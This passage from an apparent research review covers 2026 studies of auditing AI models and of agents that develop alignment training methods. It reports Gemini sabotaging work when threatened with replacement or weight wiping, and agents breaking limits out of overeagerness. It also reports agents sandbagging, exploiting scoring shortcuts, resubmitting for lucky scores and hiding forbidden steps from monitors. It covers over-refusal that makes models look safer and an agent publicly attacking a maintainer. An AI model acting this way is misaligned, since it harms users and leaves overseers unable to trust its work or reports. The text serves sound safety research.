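*Gram* (Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar, 2026), from Google DeepMind, adapts Petri to test whether coding and research agents would sabotage their work. Petri's auditor sometimes pushes the target towards misbehaviour, even by writing the first words of the target's reasoning, whereas Gram's auditor normally just simulates the situation and observes. In some of Gram's 17 scenarios, a model that wanted to preserve itself or gain power would have a reason to misbehave. In others, sabotage would help the model finish a legitimate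 task by breaking a limit the user had taken for granted.

Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of the simulated runs, and in up to 8% when the auditor pushed them. Lindner and colleagues attribute many of these cases to overeagerness. Sometimes Gemini identified a scenario as fiction and played a rogue AI. At other times it pursued its task so hard that it ignored limits any employee would have understood.

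A second agent then looked for the causes by rebuilding a scenario as a fixed test, checking that the misbehaviour recurred, and changing one element at a time. In one scenario, Gemini had to summarise a budget that recommended replacing Gemini. Removing the threat of replacement, which mentioned wiping the model's weights, cut the sabotage rate from 6.2% to 0.2%. Across the scenarios, more realistic settings and fewer nudges brought the rate close to zero.

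This is fairly reassuring about ordinary use, and the 2–3% is not an estimate of how often Gemini sabotages its users' work. But users' instructions and documents vary widely, and Google can't remove every sentence that might trigger this behaviour. In a companion study, Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues gave Gemini models coding tasks in Google's real alignment software, with opportunities to weaken safeguards. The models never did so unless the prompt encouraged independent action or gave them a hidden goal.

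### Implanted and natural flaws

A flaw that researchers implant may be easier to find than one that arises in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training on one behaviour changes a small, readable part of a model's internals, whereas a natural flaw could be more spread out. Implanting one flaw can also add others by accident. In the first AuditBench models with the stricter concealment training, some training examples contained a user's message in place of the model's answer. The models learned to write replies to themselves, and did so in 20.3% of the transcripts the researchers sampled. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments.

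Researchers have started to test methods on natural flaws. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) briefly train a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour, letting only a small random share of the trainable weights change. A model that already has the behaviour should pick it up more easily. They measure this by dividing the behaviour's score after limited training by its score after training without the limit.

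Kane and colleagues tried the method on the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which occasionally claims to have run code when it can't. None of their test prompts triggered this before training, although other researchers had found prompts that did in a large search. With 5% of the weights trainable, the ratio was 0.64 for false claims about running code. It was 0.00 for lashing out at users and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that the large search had not found in the model. An auditor can use the method without knowing which prompt triggers a behaviour, but must already suspect the behaviour. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

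Anthropic (2026) also looked for natural misbehaviour in simulations with models from six developers. It cites a real case in which a volunteer maintainer of the software library matplotlib rejected an agent's code, and the agent published a personal attack on him to change his mind. Cases like this show that natural flaws exist, but not what share of them an audit would catch, because nobody has a complete list.

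### Models that notice the test

Many models can detect when they are being tested, and may behave better than they would in real use. Petri 2.0 is designed to make tests harder to recognise. A separate model checks each of the auditor's messages before it reaches the target, and sends implausible ones back to be rewritten. Anthropic also rewrote the scenarios to be more believable. Together, these changes led to a median reduction of 47.3% in the rate at which Claude models mentioned being tested.

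Anthropic could count a model's suspicion only when the model wrote it down, so some cases may have gone uncounted. As a side effect, the changes also made the opportunities for misbehaviour less conspicuous. Some models missed them, so a lower rate of misbehaviour doesn't always mean that a model saw an opportunity and declined it.

Giving the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code also makes audits more realistic. When Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) did this in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, the audits' "realism win rate" against real conversations rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. A rate of 50% would mean that a judge could not tell the two apart. The rate of reward hacking did not change significantly, so the unrealistic audits had probably not underestimated it by much. However, *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) warns that an auditor's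 results can depend on the context it receives.

In Gram, Gemini usually acted more safely when it recognised that it was being tested, but it sometimes misbehaved because it thought the test was measuring its ability to deceive.

### What a clean audit is worth

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research and found no confirmed case. Two of the models, Claude Opus 4.5 Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.5, often refused to engage with the research. When a model refuses, the auditor can't tell whether it would have done the work honestly.

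The value of a clean result depends on how many flaws the audit would have caught. Let b be the chance, before the audit, that a model has a serious flaw, and c the share of such flaws that the audit catches. If the audit never raises false alarms, the chance that a model with a clean result is flawed is:

remaining chance = b(1 − c) / (b(1 − c) + 1 − b)

Suppose b is 20%. If the audit catches 87% of flaws, as the AuditBench agent did with its best tool on the easiest models, a clean result lowers the chance of a flaw to about 3%. If it catches 22%, the average for the hardest models, the chance falls only to about 16%. Nobody knows which catch rate is closer to the truth for a natural flaw in a leading model.

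Even a good audit can miss rare behaviour. If a behaviour appears in none of 2,100 independent conversations, its true rate is probably below 3 in 2,100, or one in 700. A model that holds a million conversations a day could still misbehave in more than 1,400 of them. This limit applies only if the test conversations resemble real ones and the model doesn't behave differently in tests.

In an auditing game at the UK AI Security Institute, the red team trained models to sandbag, meaning to deliberately perform worse than they can. Shenoy and colleagues report that none of the ten detection methods in the original study reliably identified the sandbagging models. Their add-on described sandbagging in 33.0% of these models' answers, but it wrongly attributed sandbagging to 15.8% of AuditBench models and could not identify the circumstances in which the real sandbaggers underperformed.

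## Agents that develop alignment training methods

When an audit finds a flaw in a model, the developer usually removes it with more post-training, which follows the model's initial training on text and shapes how it behaves. In 2026 Anthropic published two studies in which agents, which it calls automated alignment researchers (AARs), developed the training methods themselves. In both studies the agents had a score to raise, so the results are about verifiable tasks. Most alignment research is harder to score.

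### A weak teacher and a strong student

The first study was about weak-to-strong supervision. People may eventually have to train AI systems that are better than they are at the task. Researchers imitate this situation by training a strong model on labels from a weaker one. The labels are often wrong, but the strong model can still end up better than the weak one, because it gained much of the ability it needs in its initial training and the labels only have to bring that ability out.

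Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used two small open models, with a student about eight times the size of its teacher. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people had preferred. The researchers measured success as the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

"Student" and "teacher" stand for the two models' accuracies. The ceiling is the accuracy the student reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that reaches 75% has a PGR of (75 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as it would with correct labels.

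Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. With the made-up accuracies above, these scores would mean accuracies of 64.6% and 79.4%. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) gives the cost as about $18,000 for 800 agent-hours, or $22 an hour.

Each agent had its own workspace, and all nine shared findings and code. They never saw the correct labels, but sent their predictions to a separate server, which returned a PGR. One of their simpler methods trained the student first on the half of the examples where the teacher was most confident, then on all of them in smaller steps, and reached a PGR of 0.68. A more elaborate method estimated how likely each label was to be wrong, using the teacher's confidence and the student's own predictions before training,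 then trained the student on corrected labels and reached 0.78.

The comparison with the two researchers is somewhat unfair. They only tuned existing methods, whereas the agents started with the code for those methods and could invent new ones. The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively turned the test set into a validation set, data that researchers use to choose between methods. The 0.97 may therefore be partly due to luck or to a fit to those particular questions.

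The agents did best when each one started with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight. Without these suggestions, another team of nine soon settled on similar ideas and reached almost three times the human score. This compares only two teams, so part of the difference could be chance. In earlier trials, a fixed workflow of proposing, planning, coding and testing made the results worse. Agents that could set their own order of work often tried a small experiment first and ran the full training only if the idea worked.

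### Other tasks and a production model

To see how general the methods were, the researchers applied two of them to new tasks, judging whether answers to mathematics problems and pieces of code were correct. They allowed changes to the settings but not to the methods. The best method reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, still about twice the human baseline. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's judgments before training, which were much poorer for code.

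The researchers also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training software. The improvement was half a percentage point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's announcement describes the method as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the label-correcting one, which had reached 0.78. Nobody seems to have reported trying the 0.97 method on a production model.

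Wen and colleagues suspect they did not set up the trial well. The method depends on the stronger model clearly preferring one answer over the other, and Sonnet 4's preferences were too weak to correct many labels. They had tried only one simple way of eliciting these preferences. But they also conclude that the agents tend to exploit features of the models and data they work with, so a method may fail where those features are missing.

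### Shortcuts that a held-out test would miss

Some agents found ways to raise their score without learning from the teacher. On the mathematics data, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it told the student to pick that answer. On the coding data, an agent ran the code against tests to see whether it worked. Others picked whichever of many training runs scored highest by chance, or inferred some of the hidden labels from changes in their score. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries.

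None of the researchers had predicted these shortcuts, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict, at around ten for hundreds of hours of work.

A held-out test doesn't always catch this kind of shortcut. The most common answer to a mathematics problem is often correct on new problems too, so a method that exploits this does well on both visible and hidden questions. Several such methods passed the tests on harder mathematics and coding problems, but they were useless for the study's purpose because they would not help a weak teacher with a task where no such pattern exists. The researchers therefore used only the chat data for hill-climbing, since it was harder to exploit.

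### Ten alignment failures

The second study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), was closer to what developers do when they fix a model. Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose ten kinds of bad behaviour for which benchmarks already existed. For each one, they picked a small open model that behaved that way and had agents look for a training method that would fix it.

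The work went like this for each failure:

1. Four "librarian" agents search the literature and write a shared survey, with instructions for reproducing each published method.
2. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 start work in parallel. Each reads the survey and the results so far, searches the web and chooses a method to try.
3. The agent writes a mini-paper that explains the method, the data and the reasons it might work, and cites at least five earlier works. The scaffold locks this text before the agent sees any results, so the agent can't adjust its explanation to fit them.
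4. A monitor, also running on Claude, reads the code. It rejects the method if the code uses benchmark data, or training data written by the agent or by any larger model. A second monitor checks that the mini-paper matches the code.
5. The agent trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
6. A separate evaluator tests the trained model and returns the scores. The hidden test data sit in an account that the agents have no permission to read.
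7. The result and the code go to a shared forum and leaderboard. The agent then starts a new session, with a file of notes on what it has tried.

The cycle continued for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stopped rising. The ban on training data from larger models matters because, without it, an agent could simply have taught the target to imitate Claude. About three-quarters of the methods used text that the target model had written itself.

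### Scoring a fix

Each failure had three to five benchmarks for the agents to improve. The score on each was the closed fraction, which is the share of the distance to a perfect result that the training covered:

closed fraction = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

If a model avoids deception on 50% of test items before training and 80% after, the fraction of the gap closed is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. The formula resembles PGR but uses a perfect score as its ceiling, which may be impossible to reach.

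The overall score is the geometric mean of the closed fractions, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. A method with closed fractions of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1 gets ∛(0.6 × 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.31, while the ordinary average would be 0.40. Two strong results can't easily make up for a weak one, and if one benchmark doesn't improve at all, the overall score is zero.

Chen and colleagues had good reason to use several benchmarks, because methods that agents developed on a single benchmark did little for performance on others. In a separate run, agents had only one benchmark to improve, which tested prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in a document. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two others that the agents had not worked on, it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, where the negative figure means the model got worse. In three larger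 runs on jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to help with something harmful, each team improved the score on the benchmark it was working on, but on average its winning method changed scores on the others by almost nothing.

### What the fixes achieved

The agents found a method that improved the score for all ten failures. The values below are from the charts in the first release of *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The last column gives the highest safety score of any human idea, even if that idea failed a later check on the model's abilities.

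| Failure | What the model does | Best agent method | Best human idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a score instead of doing what the user wants | 96% | 0% |
| Deception | States things it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% | 68% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in data or tool output | 79% | 15% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request in disguise | 67% | 10% |
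| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes | 60% | 0% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 57% | None submitted |
| Power seeking | Does harm or secretly gains resources for needless advantage | 41% | 23% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% | None submitted |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% | None submitted |
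| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% | 12% |

The rows are not directly comparable because the models and benchmarks differ. A 26% gain on sycophancy could be a greater achievement than a 60% gain on social bias.

For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a held-out benchmark. Some of these benchmarks were very different from the ones the agents had worked on. For prompt injection, for example, the agents improved a chatbot, while the held-out benchmark tested a model with tools. Others were closer, such as new games from the same collection for power seeking. The methods also worked when the researchers applied them to other models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large. The largest had 14 billion weights, which is still small.

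The best evidence comes from Petri, the auditing tool described in the previous section, because the researchers did not use it to choose the winning methods. The trained models behaved better than the untrained ones for almost every failure, but the improvement was not always as large as on the benchmarks. Petri's judge scored the worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 (safe) to 10. The prompt injection score fell from 8.7 to 2.1 in three-turn audits, about 86% of the way to 1. The deception score fell only from 7.5 to 5.7, about 28% of the way, although the same method had closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks. A user who pressured the model in an unfamiliar way could still expect it to lie fairly often.

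Most of the benefit also came early. For deception, a method from the middle of the leaderboard scored 5.4 on Petri, about the same as the winner. For prompt injection, the middle method scored 2.5 and the winner 2.1. In the later hours of hill-climbing, the agents may have learned more about the benchmarks than about the failures. Chen and colleagues tested only four methods for each failure, so they can't rule out a small, steady improvement.

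### Fixing ten failures at once

A method that fixes one failure could make another worse, so in two further runs the agents worked on ten kinds of harm together, with harm scored using Petri. The target models were larger, with 32 and 72 billion weights. Each run used twelve agents for a week, with eight GPUs per agent. The average harm score fell from 6.20 to 4.92 on the smaller model and from 6.54 to 4.30 on the larger one.

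Reducing one kind of harm rarely increased another, and on the larger model, 141 of the 227 methods reduced all ten kinds. But safety did conflict with usefulness. A model that refuses everything is harmless, so the researchers rejected any method that made the model refuse significantly more harmless requests. On the smaller model, 69 of the 73 rejections involved this check. The method with the highest overall score, 48, failed it, while the best acceptable method scored 21.6. Without this rule, the agents would have delivered a model that looked much safer mainly because it was less willing to help.

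### Were the agents better than human researchers?

Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the failures. The participants had up to eight hours for each idea, and their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The team then implemented the ideas and scored them the same way as the agents' methods. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so.

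Anthropic illustrated the result with a chart for deception that shows 85% for the agents and 20% for people. The agents' figure is the average of the best methods from several runs, while the human figure is the average of all six human ideas. The best human idea closed 68%, so the difference between the best agent methods and the best human idea is much smaller.

People also had only one attempt and never saw a score, whereas an agent could see which benchmark was lagging and try again. This matters a great deal with a geometric mean, because an idea that improves two benchmarks and slightly worsens a third scores zero. All the human ideas on reward hacking and social bias scored zero, and a second attempt might have raised some of those scores. Chen and colleagues accept this point and don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

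The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 noisy scores. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a typical random error of 4 points, the highest score would be about 10 points too high by luck. An error of that size could explain much of the agents' lead on deception, but not their lead on jailbreaks, where they closed 67% of the gap and the best human idea closed 10%.

The two best ideas for deception, one from the agent and one from humans, were very similar. Both trained the model to answer a question under pressure the same way it answered the plain question. The agent's version added pairs of examples that differed only in whether a statement was true or false. This taught the model to correct false statements without contradicting everything a user says. The human idea also had controls for this problem, so in this case the agent seems to have gained more from testing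 and refining than from a better starting idea.

The agents were cheaper than people. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, so five agents working for 48 hours cost at most $960, plus the cost of GPUs. The researchers paid people $150 an hour, or up to $1,200 for a single untested idea. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine what the agents find.

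### Starting from a human idea

The researchers also tested whether agents do better when they start from a human idea. They gave one idea to each of 30 new runs, which performed about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. In a separate test on jailbreaks, they gave five agents five different human ideas. The agents tried a wider range of methods at first, but after about 20 attempts they had converged on the same few, and the extra variety did not improve the result.

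This seems to conflict with the first study, where different starting points helped. One possible reason is that the agents in the second study all had a survey of published methods, so they were less likely to miss a good approach. The survey also means that every run had human ideas to draw on. For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used one published technique, which trains a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. The experiment shows that one more idea from an expert added little to what the agents could read, but not that they could have managed without the literature.

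### The cost to other abilities

The evaluator also tested each trained model on general knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions. It rejected a method only if the model's performance fell so far that the 95% confidence intervals before and after training did not overlap. The instruction-following test had 200 questions, so each interval extends about six points in either direction, and a model could lose roughly 11 to 13 points on that test and still pass.

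Many of the winning methods used most of this allowance. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten failures, and by between 9.5 and 12 points for five of them. Any one drop could be due to chance, but if the changes were random, all ten scores would fall only about once in 1,000 times. The true probability is somewhat higher because the runs used the same questions and some shared a model. General knowledge scores held up better, as did mathematics scores in most cases. The main exceptions were the method for reward hacking, which closed 96% of the safety gap but lowered the mathematics score by 10 points, and the method for social bias, which lowered it by 5.

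Anthropic wrote in its summary of the study that the fixes improved benchmark scores "without degrading capabilities", but the ten drops contradict this. Chen and colleagues are more careful in the current version of the paper, where they changed their claim that the methods worked while "preserving" general capability to "largely preserving". They also now describe the human methods as "one-shot" in the abstract, and call the benchmarks "pre-specified" instead of "objective".

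The change of title follows the same pattern. The new title omits "reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterized failures, meaning those that researchers can already define and measure. The main results are the same in both versions. The new title is more accurate because the agents reliably raised benchmark scores, but the audits of deception showed that much of the problem can remain even when the score is high. The new title also excludes alignment work without benchmarks, where Bowkis and colleagues expect systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice.

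### A weaker Claude trains a stronger one

Up to this point, a strong model had been improving weaker ones. Developers who want AI to help align its successors need a weaker model to improve a stronger one. Chen and colleagues therefore gave Claude Sonnet 5 the task of improving an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had been through some initial training on good behaviour but not most of Anthropic's alignment training. The early Opus was only slightly more capable, scoring 158 to Sonnet 5's 156 on an index that combines many benchmarks.

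Sonnet 5 could write training data but could not change the training method. It had to reduce all ten failures at once, without making the model refuse more harmless requests or get better at recognising tests. It tried more than 50 sets of data in about 60 hours. The best set had about 2,400 examples, built from simple templates and public datasets. Training on it closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

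The result is impressive for so little data, but the comparison favours Sonnet 5. Here the agent was trying to raise the Petri score, whereas in the main experiments Petri was an independent test. The released model's training also had to cover far more than these ten failures. The researchers did not test whether the improvement would survive the extensive further training that a model goes through before release.

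Anthropic also described the new data as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. This figure does not appear in the paper, which compares the 2,400 examples with two published projects that used about 300,000 and 1.4 million, or about 125 and 580 times as many. None of these ratios is a useful measure of efficiency, because the larger datasets served broader purposes.

### Cheating and how the researchers looked for it

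After each run in the main experiments, a monitor read the agents' full records, including their written reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed anything suspicious. It confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In the others, agents imitated the format of a benchmark in their training data or tried to hide a forbidden step from the reviewer, and a few did more than one of these. Only one case involved a method that reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none produced a winning method.

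Resubmitting an unchanged method is the mildest of these offences. An honest search benefits from luck in much the same way, because an agent that tries 30 slight variations of one method also gets 30 chances at a high score. The held-out benchmarks and Petri protect against both, since a lucky score on one test is unlikely to recur on another.

The 2.4% is a minimum because the monitor relied partly on agents writing down what they intended, and could miss cheating when they didn't. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most cases, since Opus 4.8 still tends to write down its intentions. A model that reasoned less openly could cheat more often and have a lower recorded rate. Chen and colleagues also note that their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

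Researchers at Arcadia Impact had more trouble with their own experiments, described in *automated alignment runs are hard to study*. Each run left a couple of hundred proposed code changes written in dense jargon, and people who looked through them often got the wrong impression. Some agents cheated blatantly when told to raise a score, while other runs went smoothly, and the researchers could not easily predict which would happen. Agents also misunderstood what a score was meant to measure. A mini-paper like those in Anthropic's study would make such runs easier to follow, but the agent writes it before the experiment, so a reader would still have to check the code and results to find out whether the method worked for the stated reason.

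## Research that is hard to check

The agents that trained models to lie less or to resist jailbreaks could use benchmarks to check whether a method worked. Much of alignment research can't be scored this way. For example, someone has to judge whether an honesty test on a small model reveals anything about a larger one, and no script can check that judgment. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that if agents take over such judgments, a developer could release a dangerous model while believing it to be safe.

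### From an honest mistake to a misaligned model

The argument concerns a plan that several AI safety researchers have proposed in some form. Agents do research on how to align the next, slightly more capable model. People and agents combine the results into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new model is not scheming (covertly pursuing a goal of its own). If the estimate is good enough, the developer deploys the model, which then helps to assess its successor. The argument has five steps:

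1. The assessment depends on tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed.
2. Agents learn these tasks from human feedback, so they learn the flaws too, and their research will contain mistakes that reviewers miss.
3. Such mistakes will be harder to spot than the ones in human research.
4. Later experiments usually correct mistakes in science, but here a developer may discover the mistake only when a deployed model does serious harm.
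5. A developer could therefore have a large body of convincing research and still release a misaligned model.

Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons for the third step. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Agents also make mistakes that a person wouldn't think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. They produce more than anyone can read carefully, and some arguments about very capable systems may be too hard for people to follow.

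The last reason is that copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which makes their results hard to combine. Suppose a developer starts with a 20% chance that a model is scheming, and ten studies each double the odds that it isn't. If the studies are independent, the odds rise from 4 to 1 to 4,096 to 1, and the chance of scheming falls to about 0.02%. If all ten rely on the same doubtful assumption, they may provide little more evidence than one study, which would raise the odds only to 8 to 1 and leave an 11% chance of scheming. Each study could be correct on its own terms, and the only mistake would be treating them as independent.

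All of this can happen without an agent intending harm. In an honest error, the agent tries to do the research properly and gets it wrong. This is probably what happened in the shadow evaluation when an agent tried a few warning signals and concluded that none could ever work. Reward hacking is also possible without a score, because an agent can win a reviewer's approval by making unfinished work look finished. Bowkis and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed impossible coding tasks in 29% of samples. In sabotage, a misaligned agent corrupts research on purpose. Bowkis and colleagues set this danger aside to show that the plan could fail without it.

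### Which steps are convincing

The point about combining evidence is the strongest part of the argument. The problem it describes also affects human research, and more experiments of the same sort don't fix it. The first step also has a historical precedent. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted, without good evidence, that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether. They gave up the idea only after the Michelson-Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905.

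The third step is the most open to doubt. Bowkis and colleagues infer it mainly from how developers train models, and nobody has measured whether reviewers miss more errors in agents' research than in comparable human research. Agents are also easier to scrutinize than humans in some ways, because they can leave a complete record of their work, and a reviewer can rerun them from any point or plant errors to see who notices. When Bai and colleagues had an agent rerun interpretability projects, it found 51 problems that human experts had overlooked.

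The fourth step is weaker for current models than for future ones. Current models often misbehave in obvious ways, as Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge, so developers get some warning before a catastrophe. They can't count on that warning once models are more capable than the people studying them.

### What Bowkis and colleagues propose

One proposed way to train agents for tasks that people judge badly is to train them on similar tasks that people can judge, and hope that the skill carries over. For instance, an agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests and then design better ones. It is difficult to confirm that the skill carried over, because that requires judging the harder task.

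The second is scalable oversight, methods that let people supervise work they could not judge unaided. In a debate, for example, two agents argue over a claim until they have narrowed their disagreement to a single step, and a person judges only that step. This works well when the claim follows from its steps, as in a proof. But a safety assessment combines uncertain, overlapping pieces of evidence, and existing methods have no good way to recombine these after judging them separately. Some of the steps would also still need judgment, although they might be easier to judge than the whole assessment.

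Both approaches need test cases with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing whether a method helps a non-expert answer questions that an expert can answer and the non-expert can't answer alone. They also suggest using finished studies that are too recent for the model to have read, and hiding errors in a set of papers to find out which review process catches them.

### Can models judge research proposals?

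Choosing which projects to pursue, a skill researchers call taste, is also hard for people to supervise. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) presents a benchmark for one part of this skill. It tests whether a model can tell which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher would prefer.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 short proposals for the benchmark, in answer to 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals where one researcher was strongly confident about both and scored them at least two points apart. That researcher's preference counts as the correct answer.

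The filtering was necessary because the researchers agreed so little. Before discussion, their preferences matched those of other researchers 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. After discussion, and counting only strongly confident judgments, agreement rose to 68%. Averaging two researchers' scores without a discussion did not improve agreement, so the discussion itself seems to have helped. In 17% of the disagreements, one of the researchers had misread the proposal. The low agreement supports the first step of the argument above, but it shows only that judgments are unreliable, not that they share a bias.

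On the final 92 pairs, Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with the labels 77% of the time. The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Pro, 41%. Models did particularly badly when both proposals answered the same question. They favoured the one that answered it more directly, although they were instructed not to focus on this. Hiding the question raised the average accuracy of five leading models on these pairs by 17 percentage points, but there were only 18 such pairs.

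Newer models were not consistently better. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025, scored 56%. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, scored 51%, and OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models from the same month each scored 48%.

### How much 92 pairs can show

A model that guesses on 92 pairs will usually score between 40% and 60%. Fable 5's score has a 95% margin of error of about 10 points either way, so its true accuracy could be anywhere from 50% to 70%. The real margin is wider, because the 92 pairs use only 50 proposals and some appear ten times.

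Fable 5 was also the best of 19 models, and if all 19 had guessed independently, the top score would typically be about 60%. There is some evidence that Fable 5 was not just lucky, since its accuracy rose from 48% to 60% as it did more reasoning, and from 46% to 58% when it scored proposals one at a time. But these results come from the same 92 pairs. The average over all 19 models was 52%, which is better evidence that models are poor at this task than any single score is.

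The gap between models and people is less certain. Four proposals appear in ten pairs each. Without those pairs, 52 remain, on which Fable 5 scored 62% and people about 70%. An eight-point difference on so few pairs could easily be due to chance.

Nobody carried out the projects, so the labels record which ones researchers preferred, not which would have taught more. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels, so a model may score lower for not sharing that person's preferences. The main test asked models to predict a particular researcher's scores. When Baig and colleagues asked for the model's own opinion instead, Claude Opus 5's score rose from 51% to 62%. Haiku 4.5's rose from 56% to 62%, though its strong result depended heavily on the four frequent proposals.

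A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and the models could not search the web. The objection is fair, and a real selection committee might do better or worse than 77%.

Other benchmarks use different substitutes for quality. *TastyBench* ranks papers by how quickly they gather citations, and Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) label 1,099 real proposals based on what reviewers wrote. *Decision-Centric Research* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is an extreme example of how misleading a substitute can be. It used written rules to generate the correct answers to 2,000 research decisions, such as whether to abandon a direction. A tiny model trained on such answers matched 89.4% of them on new cases, while the much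 larger DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, without that training, matched 36.4%. The tiny model had learned the rules, but that doesn't mean it knew when to abandon a project. In an earlier version, a model that had not seen the answers agreed with only 15 out of 60.

### Choosing one proposal out of sixteen

Small differences in judgment compound when an agent chooses among many ideas. Suppose an agent picks one of 16 proposals by a knock-out tournament. The best proposal has to win four comparisons in a row, so if each comparison is right with probability p, that proposal wins the tournament with probability p⁴.

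| Accuracy of each comparison | Chance that the best of 16 wins |
|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 6% |
| 60% (Fable 5 on TASTE) | 13% |
| 77% (estimate for people) | 35% |
| 90% | 66% |

At 60% accuracy, the agent picks the best proposal only about one time in eight, while people pick it about one time in three. Deciding each comparison by a majority vote of three independent judges raises the chance to only 18% for the agent, compared with 56% for people. Three copies of the same model would gain even less because they would often make the same mistakes.

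The calculation treats every comparison as equally hard. In practice, the best proposal would easily beat a terrible one and might lose to one that is nearly as good, which would do little harm. But TASTE uses pairs where a researcher saw a clear difference, so accuracy on closer pairs would probably be lower.

### Can cheap experiments make up for poor taste?

If experiments are cheap, an agent can try all 16 proposals instead of choosing from the text alone. After its first study of automated alignment researchers, Anthropic suggested that many attempts might make up for a lack of taste, and that agents might succeed in directions an experienced researcher would have abandoned. At that study's cost of $22 an hour, ten-hour pilots of all 16 proposals would cost about $3,500.

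Models are much better at choosing experiments when they can see the results. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave 20 models eight research problems in AI development. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, and the same separate coding agent ran the experiments for every model. Sherburn measured taste by how much computing a model needed to match a human expert's score. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempt on each task, at about a thirtieth of the average cost of an expert's run. With only eight tasks, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but its low end is still above human level.

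The findings of TASTE and TasteVal are compatible because the two papers test different skills. In TasteVal, someone else had chosen the problem and a score showed whether the model was making progress, as benchmarks did for the agents that reduced alignment failures. In TASTE, the models had to judge a project before it started. A model can be good at making progress on a chosen problem but poor at judging projects in advance, and short experiments help mainly with the former. A ten-hour pilot can show that a method raises a benchmark score, but not whether the benchmark measures anything important.

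Anthropic accepts this limit and expects the main bottleneck to move from having ideas to evaluating them. Results on ordinary work without a simple score also support this view. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

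### Agents that help people find errors

Agents can also help with the evaluation. A person who could never find a mistake in 20,000 lines of code may be able to confirm it in a minute once an agent points to the right line. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system built around this idea and tests whether it helps.

A project in DiscoveryAgent consists of rounds, each of which tests one hypothesis:

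1. An agent suggests hypotheses based on the findings so far. A scientist picks one, edits it or writes a different one.
2. A director agent investigates the hypothesis without further help. It sends questions to other agents that search the literature, write code and analyse data, and a review agent criticises the work from time to time.
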